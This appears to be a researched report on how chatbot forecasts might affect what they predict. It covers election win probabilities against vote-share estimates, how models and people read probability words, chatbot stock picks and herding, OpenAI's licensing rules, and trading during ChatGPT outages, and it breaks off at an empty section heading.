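A chatbot that answers an election forecasting question can name a winner, give the chance of winning, or estimate the vote. In experiments, people who see a win probability expect a more lopsided race than people who see an estimate of the vote. This happens even though a win probability looks like a hedge, which is meant to weaken readers' reactions, because an 80% chance means the favorite may lose.

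### Why 52% of the vote can be an 80% chance

Suppose polls suggest that a candidate will get 52% of the two-party vote. The candidate loses only if this estimate is more than 2 points too high. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, that happens about 20% of the time, so the candidate has about an 80% chance of winning.

The chance of winning depends heavily on the size of the typical error. An expected vote of 52% gives an 84% chance if the standard deviation is 2 points, 69% if it is 4 and 63% if it is 6. Small changes in the expected vote also matter. With a standard deviation of 2.4 points, raising it from 52% to 52.5% lifts the chance of winning from 80% to 85%.

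The statistician Andrew Gelman (2020), in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, points out that newspapers used to report a standard deviation of 2 points as a margin of error of 4. They would have called a race with one candidate at 52% a "statistical dead heat", while a modern forecaster could give the same candidate an 84% chance of winning. Neither description is wrong, but a voter could easily react to them differently.

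A win probability also depends on the forecaster's guess about how wrong the polls could be, which readers rarely see. Many forecasters gave Hillary Clinton more than a 90% chance of winning in 2016. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) blames this on underestimates of polling error, which is often about twice as large as the margins of error that pollsters publish.

### How people read the two numbers

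Westwood and colleagues showed 4,151 members of a Pew survey panel a forecast for an imaginary Senate race. Candidate A was well qualified and shared most of the participant's views, while candidate B was less qualified and did not. Participants were randomly assigned to see A's expected vote share, A's chance of winning, or both. The vote shares ranged from 45% to 55%, and the corresponding chances of winning from 13% to 87%.

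| Forecast shown | Average vote share participants expected | Average chance of winning they gave |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

The two forecasts describe the same hypothetical polls, but people who saw the 87% win probability expected a landslide. Across all the forecasts, seeing a win probability also made participants about 7 points more certain of the result on a 100-point scale.

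Some participants confused win probability with vote share. Of those who saw only a win probability, 8.6% gave a vote share within one point of it. Only 0.6% of those who saw a vote share gave an estimate that close to the matching win probability.

This helps estimate how many people misread a price as a vote share, which the betting-market arithmetic left open. The 87% forecast raised the average expected vote by 8.1 points. If everyone had read 87% as the vote share, the increase would have been 30.5 points, so the actual increase was about 27% of that. If 27% is roughly the right rate of misreading, then at a displacement rate of 60%, refusing would still help when the substitute is a price of 58% but would backfire at 70%. However, people may misread the number less when it is closer to 50%.

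Nate Silver, who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, objected that the participants were underconfident, not overconfident. Gelman saw no evidence for this, but the last column of the table supports Silver, because people who had just read that A had an 87% chance estimated it at about 70%. In *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper* (Messing), one of the study's authors accepted the point and agreed that probabilities give people a slightly better idea of who will win. Even so, the win probability made the race look less competitive than the vote share did.

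Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen found the same difference in their own experiments, which Gelman reviewed. In one, 1,163 people saw forecasts for the 2016 presidential race. Those who saw Clinton's chance of winning expected her to get 60.5% of the vote, although the forecast gave her 52.6%. But Urminsky and Shen found no significant effect on whether people intended to vote, even after combining four studies with 854 participants. With a sample that small, they could easily have missed an effect large enough to matter in a close election.

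### A game in which voting cost a dollar

About 93% of the participants in the Senate survey said they would vote whichever forecast they saw, but saying so takes no effort. Westwood and colleagues therefore ran a game in which voting cost money. They gave 1,171 people $15 each and assigned them to one of two teams in each of five rounds. A vote cost $1 and raised the team's chance of winning. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost.

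Before deciding, players saw their team's expected vote share, between 40% and 60%, and its chance of winning, between 1% and 90%. The researchers said these numbers came from a poll of the players but had chosen them at random.

Players voted less often as the chance of winning moved away from 50%. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1) when the chance was 20 points away from 50%, and by 6.9 points when it was 40 points away. The researchers detected no effect of the vote share.

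Vote shares may still affect turnout. The estimated drop in voting for each point away from 50% was 0.17 points for the win probability and a similar 0.13 points for the vote share. But the vote share in the game never moved more than 10 points from 50%, so the researchers couldn't measure its effect precisely. A vote share of 60% could have lowered voting by almost 5 points without the researchers detecting it.

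The vote-share and win-probability formats differ mainly in how far their numbers are from 50%. In the Senate survey, a 55% vote share corresponded to an 87% win probability. At the rates estimated from the game, showing the vote share would reduce voting by about 0.7 percentage points, and showing the win probability would reduce it by about 6.3.

A commenter on Gelman's post objected that staying home was usually the right choice in the game. A decisive vote changed a player's payoff by $4, from losing $2 to gaining $2, so paying $1 to vote made sense only if the chance of being decisive was more than 25%. On this view, the probabilities helped players see that they were wasting their money.

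But the players don't seem to have made this calculation. In a follow-up with 238 people, the researchers varied the stated group size from about 32 to about 512. Although one vote matters much less in a large group, the size made no difference to how players responded. *Jumping on the bandwagon and off the Titanic* (2024) similarly describes a laboratory election in which turnout fell as the electorate grew, but by less than theory predicted. People seem to consider roughly whether a race is still open rather than how likely their vote is to decide it.

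### From lower turnout to a different result

Lower turnout can change the result only if it falls more among one side's supporters than the other's. In the game, the researchers found no sign that the favored team and the trailing team reacted differently, but they suspect that real forecasts affect the favorite's supporters more. In their survey, win probabilities increased certainty most when the participant's own candidate was ahead. And in 2016, when the favorite was a Democrat, the websites that published win probabilities had left-leaning audiences.

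Suppose a candidate has 52% support and an 80% chance of winning, and 65% of each side's supporters would normally vote. If the rate found in the game applied, seeing the 80% figure would lower a reader's chance of voting by 5.1 percentage points.

| Who sees the forecast | Leader's final vote |
|---|---|
| Half of each side | 52.0% |
| 60% of the leader's supporters, 40% of the opponent's | 51.6% |
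| All of the leader's supporters, none of the opponent's | just under 50% |

Even a strong response would therefore probably not overturn a four-point lead. It could matter in a race like Michigan's in 2016, which Clinton lost by 0.2 points.

Urminsky notes a trade-off that limits how much accurate win probabilities can affect results by lowering turnout. In a close race, an accurate win probability is near 50% and discourages few people from voting. In a lopsided race it discourages more, but many more would have to stay home to change the result. This limit doesn't apply to an inaccurate forecast, which can make a close race look safe.

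Field experiments disagree about whether closeness affects turnout. Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *One in a Million*, gave people polls showing either a close or a lopsided race. The polls changed people's beliefs about the race but not whether they voted. A much larger trial during the 2014 elections for governor also found little relationship. The researchers caution that their conclusion depends on how much the polls changed people's beliefs.

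Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024), in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, reached the opposite conclusion. The method of delivery may explain some of the disagreement. Westwood and colleagues describe earlier trials in which news of a close race raised turnout when people heard it by telephone, but not when it came on a postcard they may never have read. A chatbot user has asked for the forecast and will probably read it, so the telephone trials seem the better comparison.

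In American surveys from 1952 to 2016, people who expected one candidate to "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to vote than those who expected a close race, after adjusting for party, past voting and the actual margin. Other differences between the two groups could explain this gap. It is about half the drop in turnout estimated from the game for an 80% forecast, and well below the 11-point drop that Morton and colleagues found when French overseas voters already knew the winner. The estimate from the game is probably near the upper end of the effect a chatbot's forecast could have.

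These experiments also don't measure the bandwagon effect. Players in the game couldn't switch teams, and the field trials measured turnout, not choice of candidate. Urminsky and Shen found that the format of a forecast affected attitudes toward the candidates, but a change in attitude may not change a vote. The response strength of 0.2 in the worked examples, where voters move towards the leader, is therefore still an assumption. If forecasts have any net effect, the evidence on turnout suggests that they are more likely to be self-defeating.

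### More than one correct forecast

One commenter on Gelman's post said that forecasters should allow for the effect of publishing their forecasts. Another replied that several different win probabilities could then be correct for the same race. This can happen if readers mistake a win probability for a vote share. Each vote-share forecast in the first section has only one correct value, as long as a × r stays below 1.

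In a tied race where the typical error is 2.4 points, a × r is 0.1 and every reader makes this mistake, a published forecast of 50% changes no votes, so it is correct. A forecast that A has a 98% chance raises A's expected vote by 4.8 points, to 54.8%. A candidate expected to get 54.8% has about a 98% chance of winning, so this forecast is also correct. The same forecast for B would be equally correct, so a forecaster with a perfect record for accuracy could still have chosen the winner.

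With these numbers, at least 58% of readers would have to take the win probability literally for the danger to arise. The Senate survey suggests that the average reader moves only about 27% of the way toward a literal reading, so the danger is remote unless voters respond much more strongly than the example assumes.

A mistaken win probability can also spread to other forecasts. On election night in 2018, FiveThirtyEight's live model handled partial vote counts incorrectly and briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House. At about the same time, the price of a Republican win on the betting site PredictIt rose above 50%, and US government bond yields rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, according to Westwood and colleagues. Someone who checked the model against the betting market might have found the same error there.

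### What readers hear in "likely"

Chatbots often say that a candidate is "likely" to win instead of giving a number. A model might use this word for an 80% chance while a reader takes it to mean about 65%, as Kejriwal (2026) explained in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*. The underlying study appeared in NPJ Complexity, after an earlier version titled *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024).

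The researchers asked models to assign a probability to each of 17 phrases and compared the answers with an existing survey of 123 people. The median answers from GPT-4 and people differed by 15 percentage points for "likely" and by 10 points each for "probable" and "unlikely". They were the same for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even".

If a model used "likely" for an 80% chance in an election forecast and readers took it to mean 65%, the word would unintentionally understate the forecast. With a typical error of 2.4 points, an 80% chance corresponds to 52% of the vote and a 65% chance to 50.9%, so those readers would infer less than half of the forecast lead.

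The gap seems to be smaller in newer models. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared 19 models, including GPT-5.5, with averages from 20 older studies of people. The average values of "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 for people and about 96 for the models, so the models' values are about 5 points higher per word. The two studies used different human data, which may account for part of the change.

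The total of 85 also means that readers infer different odds depending on which candidate the chatbot describes. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 65% and "unlikely" to mean 20% will give the leader a 65% chance if told that the leader is likely to win, but an 80% chance if told that the trailing candidate is unlikely to win. A developer who wants to limit the effect of a forecast would therefore do better to have the chatbot describe the favorite, although these studies tested the words in isolation, not in answers about elections.

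"Possible" is a particularly poor word for a forecast. The models assigned it a probability of about 51% on average and people about 37%, and people disagree widely about its meaning. Some models also use words inconsistently. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number and asked for a word to describe it, then asked separately what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 15. The small model GPT-5.4 nano missed by 27, slightly worse than if it had always answered 50.

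### Ranges, caveats and long answers

In the Senate survey, half of the participants who saw a vote share also saw a 2-point margin of error. The margin didn't change their estimates or their certainty.

The margin of error was also too narrow to match the win probability. In Messing's published code, the margin reflects the error in an average of 20 polls, while the win probability reflects the much larger spread of individual polls. A forecast of 55% plus or minus 2 points would make victory almost certain, whereas an 87% chance corresponds to a margin of about 9 points. The mismatch probably doesn't explain the main result, since participants who saw the vote share had stronger evidence that A would win and were still less confident. But it leaves open whether a wide margin of error would have made people more cautious.

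The survey didn't test a written disclaimer, such as a sentence warning that the chatbot may be wrong. Mark Steyvers and colleagues, whose work Petridis and colleagues summarize, found that people overestimate chatbots' accuracy and that longer explanations increase confidence even when the answers are no more accurate. Several paragraphs of caveats might therefore make a forecast more persuasive. A single clear sentence seems safer, but this needs testing on election questions.

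Hedging can also cause displacement if readers find the answer useless. On the eve of the 2024 election, Silver gave Trump and Harris equal chances, and the New York Times had them within a point of each other in six swing states. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) defends forecasts like these by comparing them to a bookmaker's even odds on two well-matched teams. Under the reaction rule, a forecast of 50% has no effect. But a reader who thought the forecasters had given up could have gone to Polymarket and found Trump at about 58%.

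### Three answers to one question

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot who will win, and the chatbot estimates that candidate A will get 52% of the vote and has an 80% chance of winning. The table shows predictions based on the experiments for three possible answers. The predictions use the game's turnout rates, which are probably too high for a real election.

| Answer | What readers are likely to expect | Turnout among readers |
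|---|---|---|
| "A will win" | A victory of unknown size | Probably at least 5 points lower |
| "A has an 80% chance of winning" | Around 60% of the vote for A | About 5 points lower |
| "A should get 52%, give or take 5 points" | About 52% for A | About 0.3 points lower, possibly unchanged |

The first row is the least certain because the experiments did not test a prediction that names a winner without giving a probability. Westwood and colleagues argue that many people already treat an 85% chance as a win. If so, naming the winner would have much the same effect as giving a high probability. But readers might distrust a chatbot that sounds too sure.

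If voters instead rally to the leader, the vote share still has the smaller effect of the two numerical answers. With the first section's illustrative reach and response strength, the vote would move by 1 point if readers expect A to get 60%, and by 0.2 points if they expect 52%.

Forecasts of vote share are likely to influence the election least, but they also give readers the poorest idea of who will win, because they don't directly state a candidate's chance of winning. In the Senate survey, people who saw a forecast giving A 55% of the vote put A's chance of winning at only 60%, when the researchers' figure was 87%.

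A chatbot could give both the win probability and the vote share. Of participants who saw both, 2.1% gave a vote share that matched the win probability, compared with 8.6% of those who saw the win probability alone. Putting the vote share first may help a little, since participants who saw the win probability first gave slightly more extreme estimates. But participants who saw both numbers were still more certain that the leader would win than those who saw only the vote share.

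## Investment predictions: written limits and actual answers

OpenAI's written rules limit tailored financial advice that requires a professional license, but they don't restrict financial forecasts. For example, they don't mention predictions that a share price will rise. When researchers asked chatbots which shares to buy, the chatbots named some, and several favored similar large technology companies.

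### OpenAI's rule on licensed advice

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect on October 29, 2025, banned using its services to give "tailored advice that requires a license" without proper involvement by a licensed professional. The examples were law and medicine, not finance, although personal investment advice often requires a license. Another clause banned automating high-stakes decisions about "financial activities and credit" without human review. Neither clause obviously applies to someone who reads a forecast and then decides what to buy.

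On November 3, several news outlets reported that ChatGPT would no longer give financial or legal advice. The marketing news site PPC Land traced the story to a single report by the outlet Nexta, which had noticed the clause in the new document. David McSweeney, a search consultant, found the same restriction in an archived copy from March 2025. The restriction looked new because OpenAI had merged several policies into one. Grok also confirmed the false reports until McSweeney gave it more detail.

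OpenAI said at the time that ChatGPT's behavior had not changed. The law firm Baker Donelson wrote in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that people could still ask for financial advice, and described the revisions as essentially an attempt to limit liability. On Reddit, some users reported refusals while others got normal answers to similar questions. Chatbots' answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a few refusals in a week when people were looking for them are weak evidence of a new restriction.

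OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, apply the rule to people "building or offering AI tools" that give others tailored advice requiring a license. They also forbid anyone to imply that the AI has professional credentials. McSweeney had read the old clause as a limit on using ChatGPT to advise other people, and the new wording makes that reading explicit. Users do not break the rule by asking ChatGPT about their own savings or whether the stock market will fall next year.

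### Personal advice and public forecasts

Financial law generally treats advice to a particular client differently from commentary for the public. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the US Supreme Court ruled that a publisher of investment newsletters did not have to register as an investment adviser, because the newsletters gave every reader the same impersonal advice. The European Union's main investment law, MiFID II, similarly defines investment advice as a personal recommendation to a client.

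The distinction makes sense if the aim is to protect clients. An adviser who knows a client's age, income and debts can steer them into an unsuitable investment, and the client has reason to trust the recommendation. A licensed adviser therefore owes the client a duty of care, carries insurance and answers to a regulator, as PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026) explains. None of these obligations apply to general-purpose AI models.

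But the distinction works poorly as a limit on reflexivity. Telling one 58-year-old to put a tenth of her pension into a company's shares is tailored advice, but it will barely affect the price. A chatbot could move the price by telling ten million people that the shares will rise by 20%, even though that forecast isn't tailored. It can also give tailored advice on a large scale by recommending the same shares to millions of people in answers that mention each person's age and savings.

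Financial regulators have mostly worried about bad advice. The European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, warned small investors in 2025 about relying on AI tools. *The Mills Review* (2026), written for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, found that about 26% of adults trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, while 9% of consumers use traditional advice. It adds that few people realize they would have no formal route to compensation if an AI tool gave them bad advice.

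Mills also raises a concern that is absent from the AI companies' election announcements. If many firms and consumers rely on similar models, they may behave alike, which could lead to herding, where many investors trade in the same direction at once. For example, if enough people had AI agents that kept moving their cash to the savings account with the best rate, banks might change their prices and products in response. Mills presents this as a theoretical possibility and does not estimate its likelihood.

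His first recommendation is that the FCA review general-purpose models that influence people's finances but fall outside its authority. Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services* says the review should take place within three to six months and cover savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt. The FCA's leadership still has to decide whether to act on the recommendations.

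Mills also wants a public-interest AI service to help people understand and manage their money. Chatbots could send users to it, as ChatGPT sent American voters to CanIVote.org in 2024. But such a service would be more likely to explain pensions than to predict share prices, so someone looking for a forecast might not stay.

### Finance products in 2026

In 2026, AI companies launched products that make their financial answers more personal. On May 15, OpenAI began letting some American subscribers connect their bank and investment accounts to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) says that more than 200 million people already ask ChatGPT about money every month, including about budgeting and investments. By November, free users in the United States could also connect their accounts.

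Users can ask ChatGPT how their portfolio is divided and why their shares moved that day. OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT is not a registered investment adviser or a fiduciary (someone legally bound to act in a client's interest), that it cannot trade, and that its answers are for "informational and planning purposes only". These disclaimers limit OpenAI's responsibility for the answers, but they don't say that ChatGPT will decline to predict a share price.

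Anthropic released a similar feature for paying American subscribers in November. CNA's *Anthropic rolls out personal finance feature for Claude* reports that Claude can read subscribers' accounts but cannot move or invest money, and that the company says it did not design the tool to give investment advice. Engadget's *Now Claude can help with your finances too* reports that Anthropic is exploring how Claude could work with licensed professionals and regulated firms. Perplexity has let users link brokerage accounts since March to ask about the risks in their portfolios, according to EMARKETER's *Perplexity expands sources of personal financial data for AI analysis*.

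These products bring chatbots closer to the tailored advice that licensing laws cover. They could also reduce herding if the extra information leads to more varied recommendations, since a retired person and a 25-year-old should hold different portfolios. But personalization will do little to prevent herding if a chatbot changes only the split between shares and cash and keeps recommending the same shares.

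OpenAI worked with more than 50 finance professionals to test the quality of ChatGPT's answers on a benchmark of personal finance tasks. GPT-5.5 Thinking, the default model for connected accounts at launch, scored 79 out of 100, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.5. OpenAI does not report how well the models predict markets.

### Which shares chatbots choose

*AI Managed Household Portfolios* (Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan, 2026) asked several models to manage household stock portfolios. It recorded each day's recommendations that day, so no model could have had data on how its picks turned out.

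ChatGPT recommended about 20 holdings and put 18% to 20% of the money into the chipmaker Nvidia. If Nvidia's shares halved and nothing else changed, a portfolio with 19% in Nvidia would lose 9.5% of its value. Gemini's picks were even more concentrated, with a median of 4.5 stocks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast also favored large, successful technology companies, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots Chase Headlines When Picking Stocks, Research Finds* (2026).

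The portfolios were also risky because their average beta, a measure of how much a share tends to move with the market, was 1.6. Shares with that beta tend to fall by about 16% when the market falls by 10%. According to a summary of the paper, when the researchers told the models to keep beta between 0.9 and 1.1, the portfolios stayed near the top of that range.

Media attention seemed to explain most of the choices. The recommended companies had appeared in nearly ten times as many news articles as the average company. The models also favored shares that had recently risen.

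The portfolios beat the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, but Carlin and colleagues found no statistically significant abnormal returns, which are the returns left after allowing for the kind of shares in a portfolio. Risky technology shares usually gain more than the index when technology does well, so a portfolio full of them can beat the index without skill at picking companies. The results are preliminary, and a longer study might detect a small advantage. But if the picks contain little information about future prices, any price rise they cause has little to do with what the companies are worth.

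Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) came closer to asking for a forecast in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a study from the Spanish market regulator. At the start of each month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 companies in Spain's main share index by how likely each was to beat the market. For each chatbot, they built a portfolio that bet on the five highest-scoring companies and against the five lowest-scoring.

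They asked in three ways. The simplest prompt told the chatbot to act as a financial manager and score each share by its expected return over the next month. A second prompt specified the measures to use, such as profit growth, debt and recent news, and how much weight to give each. In the third, a person checked the answer and had the chatbot correct its mistakes.

The chatbots misunderstood financial concepts, carried errors from one step to the next, and relied on outdated or made-up information. With guidance and supervision, they beat the market. Official company filings also made their predictions more accurate. However, the test lasted only ten months, and some supervised conversations continued after the month being predicted had begun. The researchers allowed only information from before that month, but the people correcting the chatbots may have found it hard to ignore later news.

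Most users would get something closer to the unsupervised answers, because people who can spot a miscalculated debt ratio have less need for a chatbot's stock recommendations. The four chatbots supplied enough forecasts to build a portfolio every month, whereas Gemini gave a fixed reply to election questions in 2024.

### How similar picks could move prices

A recommendation to buy Nvidia implies a forecast that its shares will do well. A chatbot that declined to predict Nvidia's share price but put 19% of a user's money into the stock would affect the market in much the same way as one that predicted the price.

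The effect on a company's share price depends on how much money follows the recommendation and how large the company is. Suppose 100,000 people each invest $500 in a chatbot's pick, for a total of $50 million. That is 0.005% of the value of a $1 trillion company, whose price would hardly move, but a quarter of the value of a $200 million company, whose price would rise sharply. The chatbots' preference for large companies therefore limits the damage, though it produces poorly diversified portfolios.

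Headlines could make the recommendations partly self-fulfilling. A company in the news gets more recommendations, users buy its shares, the price rises, and the rise makes more news. If each 1% rise led to enough extra coverage and buying to raise the price another 0.1%, that increase would add a further 0.01%, and so on, for a total of about 1.11%. If each increase were half the previous one, the total would be 2%. The actual size of this feedback is unknown, although ChatGPT outages give some evidence of how the chatbot affects trading.

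The same process could work in reverse when a company gets bad news. Professional investors who bet against the crowd would probably limit both effects, and more easily with Nvidia than with a small company whose shares rarely trade.

Investors already herded before chatbots existed, because newspapers and television gave millions of people the same headlines. Chatbots could increase herding if they turn those headlines into similar instructions for everyone, or reduce it if they talk people out of buying whatever is in the news. A developer could also randomly vary its chatbot's recommendations so that fewer users buy the same shares.

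### Advice to ordinary savers

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, found much safer recommendations. They had about 1,000 American adults describe their finances and write requests for advice on spending and investing, then used these prompts to simulate what would happen to people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year from age 22 to 89.

In each simulated year, the researchers picked a prompt written by someone in a similar situation, replaced the writer's age, income and savings with the simulated ones, and sent it to the model. A second model turned the advice into dollar amounts. The simulation then applied random changes in income, employment and share prices before the next year.

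More than 99% of the simulated people owned shares at some point, mostly through diversified funds, while a third of the real respondents owned none. The advice also led nearly all the simulated people to build substantial savings by age 30, but more than a fifth of the real respondents in every age group had less than $10,000. Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results.

The two American studies probably disagree mainly because they asked different questions.

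| | Carlin and colleagues | Choukhmane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Manage a stock portfolio | Advise on spending, and on dividing savings between stocks and safer options |
| Source of the prompts | Researchers | American adults |
| Main OpenAI model | ChatGPT 5.0 | GPT-5.2 |
| Typical advice | About 20 holdings, with 18% to 20% in Nvidia | Mostly diversified funds; people who held individual stocks had only 2% to 3% of their wealth in them |

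Choukhmane and colleagues told people to ask about stocks and safer options, which invites an answer about funds and bonds. Individual stocks were mentioned by 1.5% of respondents, compared with 11% of the model's answers. The newer model may also be more cautious, but no study appears to have given both sets of questions to the same model.

For someone with ordinary savings, the second study is probably the better guide to what a chatbot will recommend. The first is more relevant to share prices, because people who ask for individual stocks make trades that favor one company over another. Someone who buys a fund that tracks the whole market buys a little of every company. If millions of people bought such funds on a chatbot's advice, share prices in general might rise, but no single company would benefit much more than the others.

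GPT-5.2 also rarely suggested changes that would bring a portfolio back to its original mix. If rising prices increased someone's holdings from 60% shares to 65%, its advice typically left them near 65%. It didn't respond to market movements by telling everyone to buy or sell, which reduces one risk of herding. But advice to restore the original mix would help to steady the market, because people would sell after prices rose and buy after they fell. The model was no better at restoring the mix when the researchers gave it a detailed prompt that mentioned financial theory.

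The advice also relied too heavily on round numbers, such as saving 10% or 20% of income, and it let people who lost their jobs cut their spending by about half even though they had savings to draw on. MIT Sloan reports that a later version of the study added GPT 5.6 and still found that the AI often did too little to rebalance portfolios.

The wording of people's prompts also affected the recommendations they received. Prompts written by women led to a smaller share of wealth in risky assets, and to about 4% less wealth at age 60, than prompts written by men. When the researchers added a gender at random to prompts that didn't mention one, they found that differences between the questions women and men asked explained about two-thirds of the gap in recommended shareholdings, and the model's response to the stated gender explained the rest.

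*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) compared how GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each chose a conservative, balanced or aggressive portfolio for 1,000 invented investors. All three models based their choices mainly on risk tolerance and how long the person planned to invest, so users with different circumstances would not all get the same portfolio. But the test did not show whether two people with the same risk tolerance would be told to buy the same shares.

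### How many investors ask

Surveys suggest that asking AI financial questions is common, though the surveys measure different things. In Britain, 56% of adults had used AI for financial questions in the previous 12 months, according to Lloyds Banking Group figures reported by PYMNTS. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT Is Now Giving Out Personal Finance Advice* reports that 40% of the 4,000 people in a J.D. Power survey in the United States had used AI to manage their money in the previous three months.

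J.D. Power's American figure looks high. Pew found in February 2026 that 49% of adults used chatbots at least sometimes, so the figure would mean that around four in five chatbot users had recently asked about money. Chatbot use may have grown since then, or some respondents may have counted AI features in banking apps.

The best data on how many people ask AI about investing come from a survey by Choukhmane and colleagues. Of their respondents, 48% had used AI for financial advice or information in the previous three months, and about half of those users, or roughly 24% of the sample, had asked about investing. The share among American adults is probably lower, because the respondents came from an online survey platform, whose members may use AI more than most people.

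Even 24% would overstate reach measured by money invested, because many chatbot users have little to invest. Small investors matter most for the shares that large funds ignore.

Some users follow the advice. David Kendrick, an IT manager in Ohio, asked ChatGPT whether to use a raise to pay down debt or put it into a retirement account, and he followed its recommendation to choose the retirement account. But his choice didn't depend on a prediction about a particular company, and one case doesn't show how many users act on stock picks.

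### Where a refused investor might go

No study appears to have measured where people go after a chatbot refuses to recommend an investment. The easiest alternative is another chatbot, which may recommend the same kind of shares the first would have. If all chatbots draw on the same headlines, one company's refusal may change little except which chatbot people use.

Some people would do nothing, which could be worse for them than asking a chatbot. Mills estimates that low-interest accounts in Britain hold £300 billion. Someone who asks how to invest savings like these and gets a refusal might leave them there. Their money then has no effect on share prices, but they miss the ordinary advice about diversified funds that Choukhmane and colleagues found helpful. A rule that blocked all investment questions would deprive many people of this advice to prevent a much smaller number of stock picks.

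Human advisers are a realistic alternative to AI mainly for people who can afford them. Choukhmane and colleagues cite research that found high fees, poor advice, conflicts of interest and misconduct among advisers. Popular personal finance books are cheaper but often contain fallacies. In the J.D. Power survey, a little over a third of people said AI had helped them make better financial decisions, and about the same share found their bank's advice useful. The survey measured satisfaction, and people can be pleased with advice that later loses them money.

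Brokers are also building AI into their own services. In May 2026, the trading app Robinhood began offering small investors AI agents that can trade for them, according to Cohen (2026) in *Osaic's Shannon Reid warns against sharing bank data with ChatGPT*. The Paypers' *Anthropic links Claude to Plaid for finance guidance* reports that Charles Schwab blocks outside agents that act on their own and offers customers an assistant that uses the firm's internal sources.

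One advantage of a licensed broker's assistant over a general chatbot is that a regulator supervises the firm behind it. But brokers can earn more when customers trade more, and an agent that places trades removes the delay between reading a forecast and acting on it. ChatGPT and Claude cannot place trades through their finance features, so users have to do it themselves and may change their minds first.

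Social media promoters may be the worst substitute. A promoter can buy shares in a small company and tell followers that the price will rise. Their buying can then raise the price long enough for the promoter to sell to them at a profit. Members of an honest forum can cause a similar rise without planning it if they all get excited about the same small company.

In the earlier example, 100,000 people would have put $50 million into the $1 trillion company. If a chatbot refuses to answer them and 1% follow a promoter into the $200 million company instead, they spend $500,000, or 0.25% of that company's value. That is 50 times the share of the larger company that all 100,000 would have bought. If price changes are proportional to spending as a share of a company's value, refusing causes a larger price movement than answering would have when more than one in 5,000 refused users follow the promoter.

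The comparison reverses if the chatbot would have recommended the small company. Refusing then prevents a large price movement unless nearly everyone finds the same tip elsewhere. A developer worried about reflexivity would therefore have more reason to refuse to recommend small, rarely traded shares than to refuse all investment questions. OpenAI's licensing clause depends on whether the advice is tailored to a person, regardless of how easily the advice could move a price.

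## Trading when ChatGPT was unavailable

ChatGPT has gone down many times while American stock markets were open, and in 2023 Italy's data protection authority forced OpenAI to withdraw it there for four weeks. Economists have used the outages and the Italian withdrawal to study how markets behave without ChatGPT. The results give some idea of what refusing financial questions would achieve, although an outage stops all answers, not only forecasts.

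### How the outage comparison works

It is usually hard to tell whether people trade because of something they read in ChatGPT or ask ChatGPT because they already plan to trade. An outage helps separate the two because its timing has nothing to do with share prices. In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, Xiaoxue He (2026) found causes for 11 of the 21 outages in the study, including software bugs, database trouble and a power failure at a data center. None of these causes had a plausible link to the stock market.

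On March 20, 2023, for example, ChatGPT went down at 12:41 p.m. New York time and stayed down until after the market closed at 4 p.m. Xiaoxue He divided the afternoon into 40 five-minute intervals and compared trading in each share with trading in the same share at the same times on March 13, 14, 16 and 17, leaving out March 15 because ChatGPT had another outage that day.

This comparison accounts for some shares always trading more than others and for trading being busier at some times of day. It can't account for anything else that made the afternoon of March 20 unusual, so the method needs many outages. The study used 21 outages from 2023 and 2024, which lasted from 16 minutes to six and a half hours.

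### Less trading

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, found that trading in American shares fell significantly during eight ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. Two articles from Singapore Management University, where the three did the research, give different figures for the drop. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, puts it at roughly 10% of average volume, and Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, at roughly 6%.

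The drop was larger for professional investors than for small ones, and larger for companies that had just released news. It began about 30 minutes after an outage started. This suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information before trading, not to place orders.

Xiaoxue He looked only at small investors. Brokers often fill their orders away from the public exchanges, at prices a fraction of a cent better than the best quote, which makes many of these trades recognizable in market records. During outages, small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6%. Their number of trades fell by 6.3%, or about four of the 65 trades they made in an average stock every five minutes. There was no significant drop when the study treated the day before each outage as the outage.

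Outages may also have affected whether investors bought or sold. Researchers including Martin, of Washington University in St. Louis, measured how closely trades followed "AI sentiment", meaning how favorable an AI system judged the information about a company to be. Small investors' trades began to match AI sentiment almost as soon as OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the match weakened during outages, according to WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025). Short sellers, who profit when a price falls, had followed AI sentiment for years, presumably with their own tools. Of the outage results, this one comes closest to showing that what people read in a chatbot affects whether they buy or sell.

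### Whether investors trade alike

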